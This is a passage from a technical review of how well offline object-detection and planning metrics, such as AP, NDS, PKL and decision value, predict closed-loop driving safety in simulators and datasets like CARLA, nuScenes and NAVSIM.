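Li and Yang accept that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that someone must first check that the planner drives well. They tested theirs for 100,000 miles on urban roads, while PKL's planner was based on under 200 miles of recorded driving. Ivanovic and Pavone add that when a score gets worse, the planner may be the cause, and that some detectors may suit some planners better than others. They hoped to avoid the problem by using a cost function, but someone had to choose or fit its terms and weights, so this reduces the dependence on the planner without removing it. Liao and colleagues avoid the problem altogether because their coverage scores don't use a planner.

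Testing a detector with several planners would show how much the choice of planner matters, but the computing time needed to run the detector each time is an obstacle. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) reduce this time by training a small network to imitate the detector's errors. The network uses object positions, speeds and similar data instead of simulated lidar, cuts computing time by a factor of 20, and works with any number of planners. However, it processes only objects that exist, so it never reports an object that isn't there.

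For a company with one planner, the score's dependence on the planner is mostly an advantage, since the company wants to know which detector works best in its own cars. It is a bigger problem for a public benchmark, where the ranking would depend on a single planner, even for teams that will never use it.

### Probing with hypothetical objects

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a grid of phantoms similar to PKL's inside the car to decide which parts of a camera image need a closer look. Running a detector on every full-resolution frame takes too much computing power, but a detector run on a shrunken image may miss a distant pedestrian, and its output doesn't show where the pedestrian might be.

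Their method starts with the shrunken image and the action that the planner chooses from it. It then inserts a hypothetical object at one location after another and checks whether the action would change. The sensitive locations form a field:

field = { x : action with an extra object at x ≠ current action }

Suppose a controller keeps its speed unless an object requires braking. It slows down if the required braking is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, a stationary object 50 metres away requires braking of 1 m/s², so the field is a corridor extending 50 metres in front of the car. Once the car is slowing down, only an object that requires hard braking would change the action, and the corridor shrinks to 14 metres.

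The method runs the detector at higher resolution on the parts of the image that show the field. It also rechecks the detections that justify the current action, since one of them may be a false positive. It repeats the process until the action stops changing. The benchmark for success is the action the planner would choose if the detector processed the whole frame at the higher resolution.

| Dataset | Agreement, shrunken image only | Agreement, with probing | Pixels used, relative to the whole frame at higher resolution |
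|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 92.7% | 98.7% | 22% |
| Argoverse 2 | 85.3% | 98.2% | 25% |
| Argoverse-HD | 78.8% | 97.5% | 27% |

High agreement is easy to achieve because most frames require no braking, so the correction rate is more informative. The method corrected 87% to 92% of the frames on which the shrunken image had led to a different action. That share fell by 5 to 11 points without the field, and to between 39% and 44% without rechecking existing detections. Most of the benefit therefore came from confirming or removing boxes that the detector had already reported.

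These scores are meant to depend on the planner. When Pham Cong and colleagues switched to a controller that follows a curved path, regions computed for the new controller gave 97.1% to 98.5% agreement, while regions computed for the old one gave 94.6% to 97.1%. They also ran the method in closed loop in CARLA, on 155 routes with three runs each. It caused 3.07 unnecessary hard-braking events per run, compared with 3.97 for the whole frame at higher resolution. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of runs, compared with 1.1%, but this difference of about three collisions in 465 runs is not statistically significant.

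## Whether detection scores rank models as driving tests do

Guo and colleagues rescored the nuScenes submissions and found that PKL and mean average precision rank the leading detectors differently, but they did not establish which ranking is right. To find out, a researcher has to test several detectors in the same car, with the same planner, controller and routes, and count what goes wrong. If detector A has the higher score but the car crashes more often with it than with detector B, the score has misranked them.

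Such an experiment can test whether driving improves with the score across a wide range of detectors. It can also test whether the score picks the best of the top few, which is what a company choosing a detector needs to know. Most of the evidence, however, addresses the first question.

The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If the scores and the outcomes both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, then

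share of pairs in the wrong order = arccos(r) / π

A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that the score misorders 14% of pairs, and 0.8 means 20%. Among the top models the share is higher, because their scores lie closer together while luck and everything else that affects driving vary as much as before. If the top group has a fraction u of the full group's spread in scores, the correlation within it is about

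r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.805 and a third of the spread, r′ is 0.41 and the score misorders 37% of pairs.

### Sixteen detectors, one planner

Schreier and colleagues presented the main experiment of this kind at a computer-vision workshop in October 2023. They trained eight lidar detector architectures for 72 hours each and saved each one halfway through and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They then tested each detector in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes, each about 1.5 kilometres long, through six towns with dense traffic. They kept everything after the detector the same, including a neural-network planner called PlanT.

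They correlated each offline score with the average Driving Score and with the number of collisions. The correlations are absolute values, so a higher number always means a stronger correlation.

| Offline score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision (AP) | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement between plans (ADE) | 0.784 | 0.770 |
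| Average orientation similarity (AOS) | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement between plans (FDE) | 0.703 | 0.653 |

AP ignores the consequences of errors, but its correlation with collisions is still strong across these detectors. At 0.903, the correlation implies that AP misorders about one pair of detectors in seven. One would expect this if the dangerous share of errors varies little from one detector to the next. The claim that AP misleads about safety is therefore wrong for this group in general, though AP could still fail badly on an unusual detector.

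The result also weakens the case for planner-based metrics. Schreier and colleagues computed the displacement between plans with PlanT, the same planner that drove the car. That should have been an ideal setting for such a metric, but plan displacement tracked both outcomes less closely than AP did, and collisions much less closely.

Plan displacement probably did worse than AP partly because it penalises a needless stop as much as a failure to stop, though only the second normally leads to a collision. It also averages over every frame of a route, so many small deviations on quiet stretches can outweigh the two seconds before a crash. PKL compares probabilities instead of single paths, and TIP takes the planner's costs into account, so either might do better, but Schreier and colleagues tested neither. Their results are a good reason not to rely on plan displacement alone, but they don't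 show that every planner-based metric is worse than AP.

One task-aware metric predicted collisions better than AP. When Schreier and colleagues weighted objects by their inverse distance from the ego vehicle, AP's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, the highest in the study, but its correlation with Driving Score fell. They explain that the weighting favors defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route. Collisions are the more relevant outcome for judging harm, although a car can also avoid them by barely moving.

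The heading-weighted score, AOS, did slightly worse than plain AP on collisions and clearly worse on Driving Score. Heading accuracy may have mattered little because the tracker estimated speed from box centres alone, so a wrong heading did not affect the speed estimate.

NDS correlated best with Driving Score, and Schreier and colleagues looked into why. They used a version of NDS that counts a box as correct if its centre is within 1 metre of the true centre, and that omits the attribute error. When they also removed the terms for errors in position, size, heading and velocity, leaving only AP with centre-distance matching, the correlation with Driving Score was still 0.82. They conclude that matching by centre distance is better than matching by overlap, but with 16 detectors, a difference between 0.82 and 0.80 is very weak evidence for that.

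### How much sixteen points can show

Fisher's transformation gives a 95% confidence interval for each correlation. The interval for the correlation with Driving Score is 0.51 to 0.93 for AP and 0.62 to 0.95 for NDS. For the correlation with collisions, it is 0.74 to 0.97 for AP and 0.44 to 0.92 for average plan displacement. AP and collisions are therefore clearly correlated, but the exact strength of the correlation is uncertain.

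These intervals are calculated as if the 16 detectors were independent. They are too narrow, because the two versions of each architecture share a design and half their training. Counting each pair as one detector would leave eight points and widen AP's interval for Driving Score to between 0.23 and 0.96.

Overlapping intervals don't settle which metric is better, because all the metrics describe the same 16 detectors. If two metrics follow each other closely, even a small gap between their correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin's test, designed for this situation, gives the following thresholds.

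| Comparison | Outcome | Correlations | Gap is significant if the two metrics correlate at |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS and AP | Driving Score | 0.852 and 0.805 | 0.99 or more |
| Inverse-distance AP and AP | Collisions | 0.955 and 0.903 | 0.96 or more |
| AP and average plan displacement | Collisions | 0.903 and 0.770 | 0.87 or more |

NDS and AP match boxes by different rules, so they are unlikely to reach the required correlation of 0.99, and NDS's lead may well be due to chance. The other two gaps are borderline. Inverse-distance AP and AP have much in common and could plausibly correlate at 0.96. AP and plan displacement both track collisions fairly well, so their correlation might reach 0.87. All three thresholds would be higher with fewer than 16 independent detectors.

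Random variation in the driving results, by contrast, lowers every correlation, so the true relationship between detection scores and driving performance may be stronger than the table suggests.

### One planner in one simulator

Schreier and colleagues name their use of a single planner, PlanT, as an important limitation, since the planner determined which detection errors led to a crash. A more cautious planner would avoid crashing after some of the errors that made PlanT crash, but it might react badly to false detections that PlanT ignored.

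The simulator also gave the car the location of its lane and the colour of the traffic lights. This is sensible in an experiment about object detection, but it removes two other causes of failure. A car that had to detect lanes and lights with its sensors would sometimes crash because it got them wrong, so the correlation between detection scores and crashes would probably be lower.

The eight detector architectures were also similar. All of them used lidar, were trained on CARLA data and were tested by driving in CARLA. AP is more likely to misrank detectors that make different kinds of error, such as PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses a camera. In the original nuScenes results, these two have about the same mAP but very different velocity errors. The experiment did not include a pair like this.

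### A parking test with a camera

Liao and colleagues, who developed NDS-USC, a score that rises when predicted boxes cover the real object, ran a smaller closed-loop test in the simulator Prescan. A car drove itself from a hand-off zone to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path. The car followed a fixed path, and its only emergency rule was to brake fully if the detector reported an object within braking range. They tested 12 camera detectors in 100 runs each, varying the pedestrian, the walking speed, the timing and the light.

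| Score | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Coverage score alone (mAUSC) | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The coverage score alone did no better than NDS, but the average of the two did much better than either. Liao and colleagues suggest that this is because the two scores capture different failures. In most runs the detector found the pedestrian and the outcome depended on where it placed the box, which the coverage score measures. In others the detector missed the pedestrian completely, which only NDS captures.

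With 12 detectors, the 95% interval for the correlation with driving results is 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC. If NDS and the coverage score varied equally across the detectors, the published figures imply that NDS and NDS-USC correlate with each other at about 0.88. On that assumption, the difference between their correlations with driving results, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC, falls just short of statistical significance.

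The 12 detectors were also closely related. Two were existing models, and the other ten were further-trained versions of one of them, PGD. Five of the ten were trained with a loss function that rewards coverage and five with an ordinary one. On average, the coverage-trained five scored 2.9 points higher on coverage but only 0.2 points higher on NDS. If the coverage-trained versions crashed less, any score that separates the two groups would correlate well with collisions. That would be useful evidence for the training method, but weaker evidence that NDS-USC can rank unrelated detectors.

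The braking rule also favours the metric. A box placed too near makes the car brake early, which can only reduce collisions in this test, and such a box still gets a full USC score. The metric's inventors chose and ran the scenario themselves. In 2026, Liao and colleagues still cite the four correlations as validation without mentioning the number of detectors.

Despite these weaknesses, the parking test's results agree with those of the CARLA experiment in two respects. In both, NDS did at least as well as AP, and the best predictor of collisions was a score that gives extra weight to near objects or to covering them properly. The two teams used different simulators, sensors and driving systems, so the agreement is some evidence that these results are not specific to one setup.

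### Which drives the score comes from

Schreier and colleagues calculated each detector's offline scores from logs of its own 36 drives. Public benchmarks instead score every detector on the same recordings of human driving. An earlier study of steering models suggests this difference could matter a great deal.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA from camera images, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brakes. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives and the share of trips it completed while steering. They focused on a town and weather that the networks had not trained on, and on the half of the networks with the lowest steering error on recorded drives.

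| Recordings used for the offline score | Correlation of mean squared steering error with success rate |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, expert driving normally | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, with random disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, two of them angled 30 degrees to the side | 0.77 |

A recording of an expert driver shows the road only from the right position. A network that drifts towards the kerb encounters views that aren't in the recording, so its error on the recording is a poor guide to whether it will steer back. Disturbances and side cameras add such views.

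Changing the error formula also raised the correlation. With only the ordinary recordings, it was 0.39 for squared error, 0.61 for absolute error, and 0.64 for thresholded relative error, which is the share of frames in which the steering is off by more than a set fraction of the true angle. Giving more weight to errors at high speed didn't improve on absolute error.

Two networks had similar average prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second network's steering looked no worse than the first's most of the time, but it made a brief large error in a turn, which an average can hide.

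Codevilla and colleagues also simulated a developer's choice between models. In each of two towns, they compared small groups of models that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data, and checked whether the model with the lowest offline error was also the best driver. It was in 6 of 12 comparisons when they used squared error, and in 10 when they used thresholded relative error. Picking at random would have been right in nearly 5, so squared error was barely useful. But each success rate came from only 25 trips, and some of the best drivers succeeded on just one more trip than the next-best model.

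These results don't transfer directly to detection. A detector reports what is there, and a missed car is an error wherever the ego vehicle is. But a simulated car that brakes late gets much closer to other cars than a careful human driver does, and its logs include these close approaches, which are mostly missing from nuScenes. The correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 may therefore be higher than those for scores from a public benchmark. But scoring every detector on a different set of drives adds noise, which would have lowered the correlations, so the net effect is unclear. Schreier and colleagues could have settled this by also scoring the 16 detectors on one common set of recordings.

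### Lane keeping

Early studies of lane keeping also cast doubt on offline tests. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes tests of steering networks in 50 random scenarios. The offline result was acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the driving was acceptable if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. A network can pass the offline test and fail on the road, because an error of 20 degrees in a tenth of the frames averages only 2 degrees. According to Schreier and colleagues, the study concluded that offline tests of steering can't serve as safety tests.

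In 2023 Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the work in simulation and with a radio-controlled car, and found closer agreement between offline and driving tests. Offline failures matched driving failures when the researchers looked at the stretch just before the car failed, compared similar-looking images and used accurate labels. Much of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from how earlier researchers compared the two tests.

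Sato and Chen (2022) compared four main types of lane detector in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. For each type, a program steered along the detected lane, and they recorded the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. They warped recorded images to match the car's new position, so that steering changed the detector's next input without the need for a full simulator.

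Sato and Chen report correlations of −0.55 or lower between the usual accuracy scores and this distance, and conclude that pursuing higher accuracy may have made driving worse. But a larger distance is worse, so a negative correlation would normally mean the more accurate detectors kept closer to the centre. Unless Sato and Chen reversed the sign, these correlations support the usual scores.

The case against ranking lane detectors by accuracy is stronger when someone is trying to fool them. With a specially designed patch on the road, SCNN had higher accuracy than PolyLaneNet, even though SCNN's lane lines were badly distorted and its car strayed farther. Across all the attack scenarios, accuracy had almost no correlation with the car's distance from the lane centre.

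### The order at the top

The larger studies of 2025 and 2026 compare end-to-end driving models rather than detectors. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) revisited Codevilla's question with 82 variants of one model, TransFuser, on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. Thresholded relative error correlated with Driving Score at only 0.56. Another metric that did well in 2018, which sorts steering into left, straight and right, correlated at 0.22.

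Detection scores reached 0.80 to 0.85 on those routes. The two studies tested different systems, so the comparison is loose. A plausible reason for the gap is that a detection score compares a predicted box with what is actually in the scene, while an action error compares the model's choice with the expert's, which is only one of several acceptable choices. A model that passes a parked van a little wider than the expert did is penalised even though it drove well.

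Aich and colleagues got a stronger correlation with Driving Score by giving more weight to errors in frames where the model's output was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs varied. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with Driving Score, or 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks instead. The formula has adjustable weights, so tuning may account for some of the gain. On long outdoor routes with a radio-controlled car, the ordinary action error tracked Driving Score more closely than the weighted one.

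Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the published results of eight driving models on both NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. NAVSIM's score combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress over a four-second path.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Driving Score on Bench2Drive |
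|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and the two benchmarks order only 3 of the 28 pairs of models differently. But all three pairs include one of NAVSIM's top three models. Among NAVSIM's top four, two of the six pairs are in the wrong order, while the bottom four models are all in the right order. The older open-loop measure, distance from the human driver's path, did far worse. Its rank correlation with Driving Score across seven models was −0.36, which is in the right direction but not statistically significant.

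SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight models on NAVSIM but comes fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That doesn't quite fit their account of the data, since the version of the Driving Score in the table leaves those penalties out. Excessive caution may still have lowered SafeDrive's score in other ways, such as by making it run out of time. The models also differ in their sensors, networks and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

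Aich and colleagues also tested NAVSIM's score, which predicted Driving Score less well in their experiment than their own metric did, at 0.69. The difference from 0.90 may largely be due to which models each study compared. Wang and colleagues compared eight models from several years of research, with Driving Scores from 46 to 89, while Aich and colleagues compared variants of a single design.

Among close variants of one design, the relationship can reverse. *iPad* (2025), which introduces an end-to-end model of the same name, compares randomly chosen training snapshots of two versions of the model, all from after the tenth pass through the training data. Snapshots with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests this is because the open-loop test assumes other road users won't react to the car, whereas real ones do.

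It is also hard to tell which of the top-ranked models drives better. Wang and colleagues note that one model's Driving Score on Bench2Drive can change by about 5 points from run to run, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 are only 6 points apart. Collision counts also vary by chance. Suppose one detector causes 20 collisions over a set of routes and another causes 24. If collisions happen independently, the standard error of the difference is √(20 + 24), or about 6.6, so a gap of 4 could easily be due to chance. Both detectors would have to drive the routes about 11 times before an average gap of 4 collisions per run became statistically significant. At three days per run on one graphics card, that would take about a month for each detector.

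## When better detection leads to a worse decision

A driving test gives one result per detector, such as a number of collisions, so it can't show what a better detection does to the decision at a given moment. For that, a researcher can take a single frame, run two perception models on it, feed both outputs to the same driving program and compare the two decisions. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, did this for tens of thousands of frames. They define the decision value of the better model on a frame as

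V = L(π(z_low), s) − L(π(z_high), s)

where z_low and z_high are the outputs of the cheaper and the more expensive model, π is the driving program, s is the labelled scene, and L is a loss that measures how bad the decision was given what was really there. V is positive if the expensive model led to a better decision, zero if it made no difference to the loss, and negative if it led to a worse one.

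### A bus in the wrong place

In one nuScenes frame, a detector misses a bus in a shrunken image but finds it in a larger version, so any count of missed objects improves. However, the system has only a camera and estimates each object's position from its box in the image. It places the bus in the car's path when the bus is off to the side, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

The driving program is the braking controller from the example with hypothetical objects, which keeps its speed, slows down or brakes hard. It looks for objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and 80 metres long, and aims to stop 2 metres behind the most pressing one. Slowing down means braking at 2.5 m/s², and braking hard means 6 m/s². The loss compares the controller's command with the braking that the labelled scene requires:

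loss = shortfall² + 0.12 × excess² + 0.02 × change from the previous command (+ 6 if the shortfall is 8 m/s² or more)

If the scene required no braking and the car had been holding its speed, missing the bus gives a loss of 0. Finding it gives a loss of 0.12 × 6² + 0.02 × 6, or 4.44, so V is −4.44, the published figure. If the bus had been in the way and required 6 m/s² of braking, missing it would have given a loss of 36 and finding it only 0.12, for a V of +35.88. The loss function therefore penalizes a failure to brake about eight times as heavily as needless braking of the same strength, a distinction that neither PKL nor TIP makes.

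### Two resolutions, several drivers

In the main comparison, the low-compute and high-compute models are the same detector, YOLOv8s, run on images 320 and 640 pixels across, respectively. Pham Cong and Ho used it off the shelf, without further training on driving data. They tested it with several driving programs, keeping each one fixed: the braking controller, a second controller that can also steer, the neural planner used in PKL, and two published planners, PDM-Closed and the simpler IDM. They also tested an end-to-end camera model, halving the width and height of its images for the low-compute version.

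| Dataset and driving program | Frames | Frames where the loss changed | Share of those that got worse | Total loss removed by always using the higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, braking | 8,008 | 2,075 | 34% | 51.7% |
| KITTI, braking and steering | 8,008 | 678 | 48% | 12.8% |
| nuScenes (85 scenes), braking | 3,376 | 273 | 40% | 16.5% |
| nuScenes (850 scenes), braking | 34,149 | 2,893 | 47% | 1.1% |
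| nuScenes (85 scenes), PKL's planner | 2,655 | 1,612 | 49% | 1.6% |
| nuPlan, PDM-Closed | 1,440 | 45 | 44% | 9.8% |
| NAVSIM, PDM-Closed | 12,146 | 1,004 | 62% | 1.3% |
| NAVSIM, end-to-end model | 12,146 | 7,596 | 42% | −0.4% |

Of the decisions that changed, 34% to 62% got worse, but most braking decisions didn't change. On the 85 nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution altered the braking loss in only 273 of 3,376 frames, or 8%. It helped in about 165 of those frames and hurt in about 108, or 3% of all frames. IDM's safety loss changed with the detector in only 5 of 1,440 cases.

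Not every worse decision is dangerous. On NAVSIM, where the share was highest, nearly all the changes for PDM-Closed affected how far the car got. Only 110 affected the score for at-fault collisions, and 43% of those made it worse. The loss for PKL's planner measures distance from the human driver's path, so a worse result there may mean only that the car would have driven differently.

### Recovered misses and new phantoms

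Higher resolution lets a detector report more objects, some real and some false. To see how this affected braking on nuScenes, Pham Cong and Ho gave correctly matched objects their true positions, which removes most position errors like the one in the bus example. The braking loss still changed in some frames.

| | Frames that got better | Frames that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution recovered a missed object that called for braking | 62% | 6% |
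| Higher resolution added a false positive that the controller reacted to | 29% | 76% |
| Average change in missed objects per frame | −1.40 | −0.60 |
| Average change in false positives per frame | +1.18 | +1.98 |

In a typical harmful frame, the detector found little of importance and added a phantom object in the corridor. In 56% of the harmful frames, it recovered no missed objects.

Both versions of the detector first kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.25. At that cut-off, the high-resolution version was not clearly better, because it produced more boxes but a smaller share of them were right (58%, against 65% at the lower resolution). Pham Cong and Ho therefore raised its cut-off until it reported about as many boxes as the low-resolution version. Its precision rose to 76%, so it now found more real objects and made fewer false detections than the low-resolution version.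 Even so, 36% of the changed braking decisions still got worse with positions estimated from the camera, and 38.5% with true positions.

Tracking doesn't remove the problem either. On KITTI, requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames changed the share by at most 7 points.

Position errors matter more for some controllers than for others. On KITTI images, giving the braking-and-steering controller true positions cut the share of harmful changes from 48% to 3% and raised the benefit of the higher resolution from 12.8% to 68.3% of the loss. For the braking controller, true positions cut the share of harmful changes only from 34% to 25%.

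In a later paper by the same lead author, which also bears on the value of good position estimates, Pham Cong and colleagues ran the same braking controller at a range of resolutions. Their method probes a planner with hypothetical objects. They checked whether the car braked in each stretch of driving that required it, and how often it braked in stretches that did not. The figures are averages over nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Argoverse-HD.

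| Image width and position estimate | Share of braking that was required | Share of required braking that happened | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels, simple estimate | 24% | 73% | 35 |
| 320 pixels, learned estimate | 47% | 62% | 53 |
| 512 pixels, learned estimate | 52% | 65% | 58 |
| 640 pixels, learned estimate | 57% | 68% | 61 |
| 960 pixels, learned estimate | 55% | 68% | 61 |
| Full camera resolution, learned estimate | 57% | 67% | 62 |

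Better estimates of distance and closing speed raised F1 by 18 points at the same resolution, but the car also failed more often to brake when it needed to. Doubling the resolution then added 9 points, and going beyond 640 pixels added almost nothing.

### Disagreement about which frames improved

Perception gain is the reduction in perception error on a frame when the better model replaces the lighter one. If it reliably indicated better driving, it would usually have the same sign as decision value. Pham Cong and Ho tested four versions of perception gain on nuScenes, from a simple count of missed objects to a risk-weighted error. Among frames where both quantities were non-zero, their signs differed on 25% to 33% for the braking controller and on 50% to 51% for PKL's planner.

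Knowing that detection improved on a frame is no better than a coin toss for predicting whether the planner's path got closer to the human driver's. It does help predict changes in braking. The braking loss got worse on 35.5% of all frames where it changed, but on only 16% to 24% of those where perception had improved. The size of the perception gain was at best weakly correlated with the size of the effect, with rank correlations of at most 0.11.

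These weak correlations are compatible with the strong ones that Schreier and colleagues found between detection scores and collisions. They compared totals over whole drives for detectors of varied quality, so much of the chance variation in individual frames averaged out.

The same change in perception can also help one driving program and harm another. It altered the loss of both the braking controller and PKL's planner on 79 frames, and on 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other, as one would expect if the two effects were unrelated. This is less surprising given that the controller's loss concerns braking for obstacles while the planner's concerns imitating a human driver, and that this planner predicts the human path less accurately than a rule that assumes constant velocity. Two programs judged by the same safety loss might agree more often.

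### Why extra information can hurt

A standard result in decision theory is that free information can't make a decision worse on average if the decision-maker uses it optimally. In *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, Xu (2026) uses a driving example to show how information can do harm when it isn't used optimally. The ego vehicle can stay in its lane or move into the left lane, where a truck is braking. The truck may be braking because a hidden vehicle on its far side is cutting in. In Xu's figures, a vehicle is cutting in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. Changing lanes in front of a braking truck has a loss of −1 if no vehicle is cutting in and +1 if one is, and staying put has a loss of 0.

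A program that detects the truck braking but still uses the overall 15% figure calculates an expected loss from changing lane of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so it changes lane. The true expected loss is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. The program would have stayed in its lane if it had not detected the braking, or if it had used the 60% figure.

The braking controller has a similar flaw. It treats every box above the confidence cut-off as a real object located exactly where estimated, so a doubtful detection can trigger hard braking. A controller that used detections optimally could still make harmful decisions on some frames, because the guarantee applies only to the average, but it would prevent harm overall if it received the new output in addition to the old one.

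A developer who installs a new detector would normally retune the software that depends on it, but Pham Cong and Ho did not. Retuning doesn't always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) improved a model that estimates distance from a pair of cameras, lowering its average error on KITTI from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two car detectors on its output. Average precision for cars fell from 39.9 to 38.8 in one detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 in the other. The new model was more accurate for near objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were far away.

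Average precision for pedestrians also fell with one of the two detectors, from 34.4 to 27.6, even though the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Noisier examples of distant pedestrians had apparently harmed the training. When Wu and colleagues left those examples out, the better distance model produced the better pedestrian detector. They did not test driving, so their experiment shows that improving one part of a system can worsen the next, but not that the car would drive worse.

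### What a share of 40% means

If replacing detector A with detector B makes 40% of the changed decisions worse, replacing B with A must make the other 60% worse, because it undoes every improvement. We would expect about 50% in either direction from two equally good detectors, so the right baseline for the range of 34% to 62% is 50%, not zero.

Pham Cong and Ho checked this by swapping detectors on 228 nuScenes test scenes. In two swaps that changed recall by less than one percentage point, 52% and 46% of the changed braking decisions got worse. In three clear upgrades, which raised recall from 0.50 to between 0.54 and 0.56, 41% to 44% of the changed decisions still got worse, but the total braking loss fell by 31% to 37% because the harm from those decisions was much smaller than the benefit from the others.

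Something similar happens whenever one model replaces another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating image classifiers, uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A classifier that improves from 80% to 85% accuracy might fix 10 answers in every hundred and break 5, so a third of the changed answers are worse. The share of harmed frames therefore can't show that a detection score ranked two detectors wrongly, because that depends on the total loss.

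### The total on 850 scenes

Always using the higher resolution removed about half the braking loss on KITTI, but only 1.1% on all 850 nuScenes scenes, with a 95% interval from −18.3% to +17.4%. Whether the nuScenes figure is positive or negative depends on a few night scenes. Leaving out the worst scene raises it to 9.1%, and leaving out the best lowers it to −2.2%. Leaving out the five most extreme scenes at each end gives 7.7%, with an interval entirely above zero.

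The result also depends on a questionable rule for how much braking a scene requires. The rule treats everything in the corridor as something to stop behind, even a car driving along at the same speed. Take two cars travelling at 15 m/s with 20 metres of usable gap between them, which is ordinary traffic:

- Under the standard rule, the car behind must brake at 15² / (2 × 20), or 5.6 m/s².
- If the car ahead might brake at 4 m/s², it would travel another 28 metres before stopping, and the requirement falls to 15² / (2 × 48), or 2.3 m/s².
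- If the car ahead keeps its speed, no braking is required.

Human drivers mostly did not brake as hard as the standard rule required. The rule required braking of at least 3.5 m/s² in 842 frames where the car was moving at 3 m/s or more, and over three quarters of those frames had a moving object ahead. Where the recording continued for another two seconds, the driver's average deceleration over that time was less than 0.5 m/s² in 87% of cases.

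Pham Cong and Ho tested a rule that allows for a lead car that might brake. Under this rule, the higher resolution removed 7.0% of the loss on the 850 scenes, with an interval from 2.8% to 11.1%. On KITTI, the benefit fell from 51.7% under the standard rule to 21.4% under the new one. The share of harmful changes stayed about the same on both datasets. On the 850 scenes, the share of harm caused by braking too little fell from 60% under the standard rule to 23% under the new one, so most of the remaining harm came from needless braking.

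The results for lidar are similar. Replacing one published detector, CenterPoint, with another, VoxelNeXt, reduced the loss by 4.3% but worsened 36% of the changed braking decisions.

### Choosing the frames to improve

Pham Cong and Ho built these comparisons into a benchmark, DEEP (Decision Evaluation for Escalated Perception), for programs that choose which frames to process at the higher resolution. On the 850 scenes, the higher resolution improved braking in 1,535 frames, or 4.5%. Using it on only those frames would remove 31% of the braking loss, while using it on every frame would remove 1.1%. No real program can achieve the 31%, because it must choose before the higher-resolution output is available.

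The benefit of such a program depends on what it is trained to predict. On the 228 test scenes, a program trained to predict decision value removed 12.7% of the loss while using the higher resolution on a fifth of the frames. The same program trained to predict the reduction in missed objects removed 0.8%. One scene supplied more than half of the larger gain, but the gap between the two was still 6.8 percentage points without the most influential scene. Other program designs showed no clear gap between the two training targets. Programs trained in Boston did no better than random choice in Singapore, and the same was true of programs trained in Singapore and tested in Boston.

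The benchmark also measures how much PKL depends on its planner. Pham Cong and Ho selected a fifth of the frames by the improvement in PKL, which they computed after both outputs were known. This selection captured 87% of the possible gain when they judged the planner against its own output on the true objects, 36% when they judged it against the human driver's path, and 24% for the braking controller.

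### From one frame to a drive

Decision value leaves out the extra time that better perception takes. The omission is minor for this detector, because the higher resolution took only 6.6 milliseconds longer on the small onboard computer that Pham Cong and Ho used, and a car at 15 m/s travels 10 centimetres in that time. With slower models, the delay can determine whether the car crashes. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, added delays to a camera-based driving network in CARLA, with 12 runs per setting. The car collided in at most 25% of runs with delays of up to 100 milliseconds, and in 83% to 100% of runs at 200 milliseconds. Lower resolution led to more red-light violations but had little effect on lane keeping, presumably because traffic lights take up much less of the image than lanes do.

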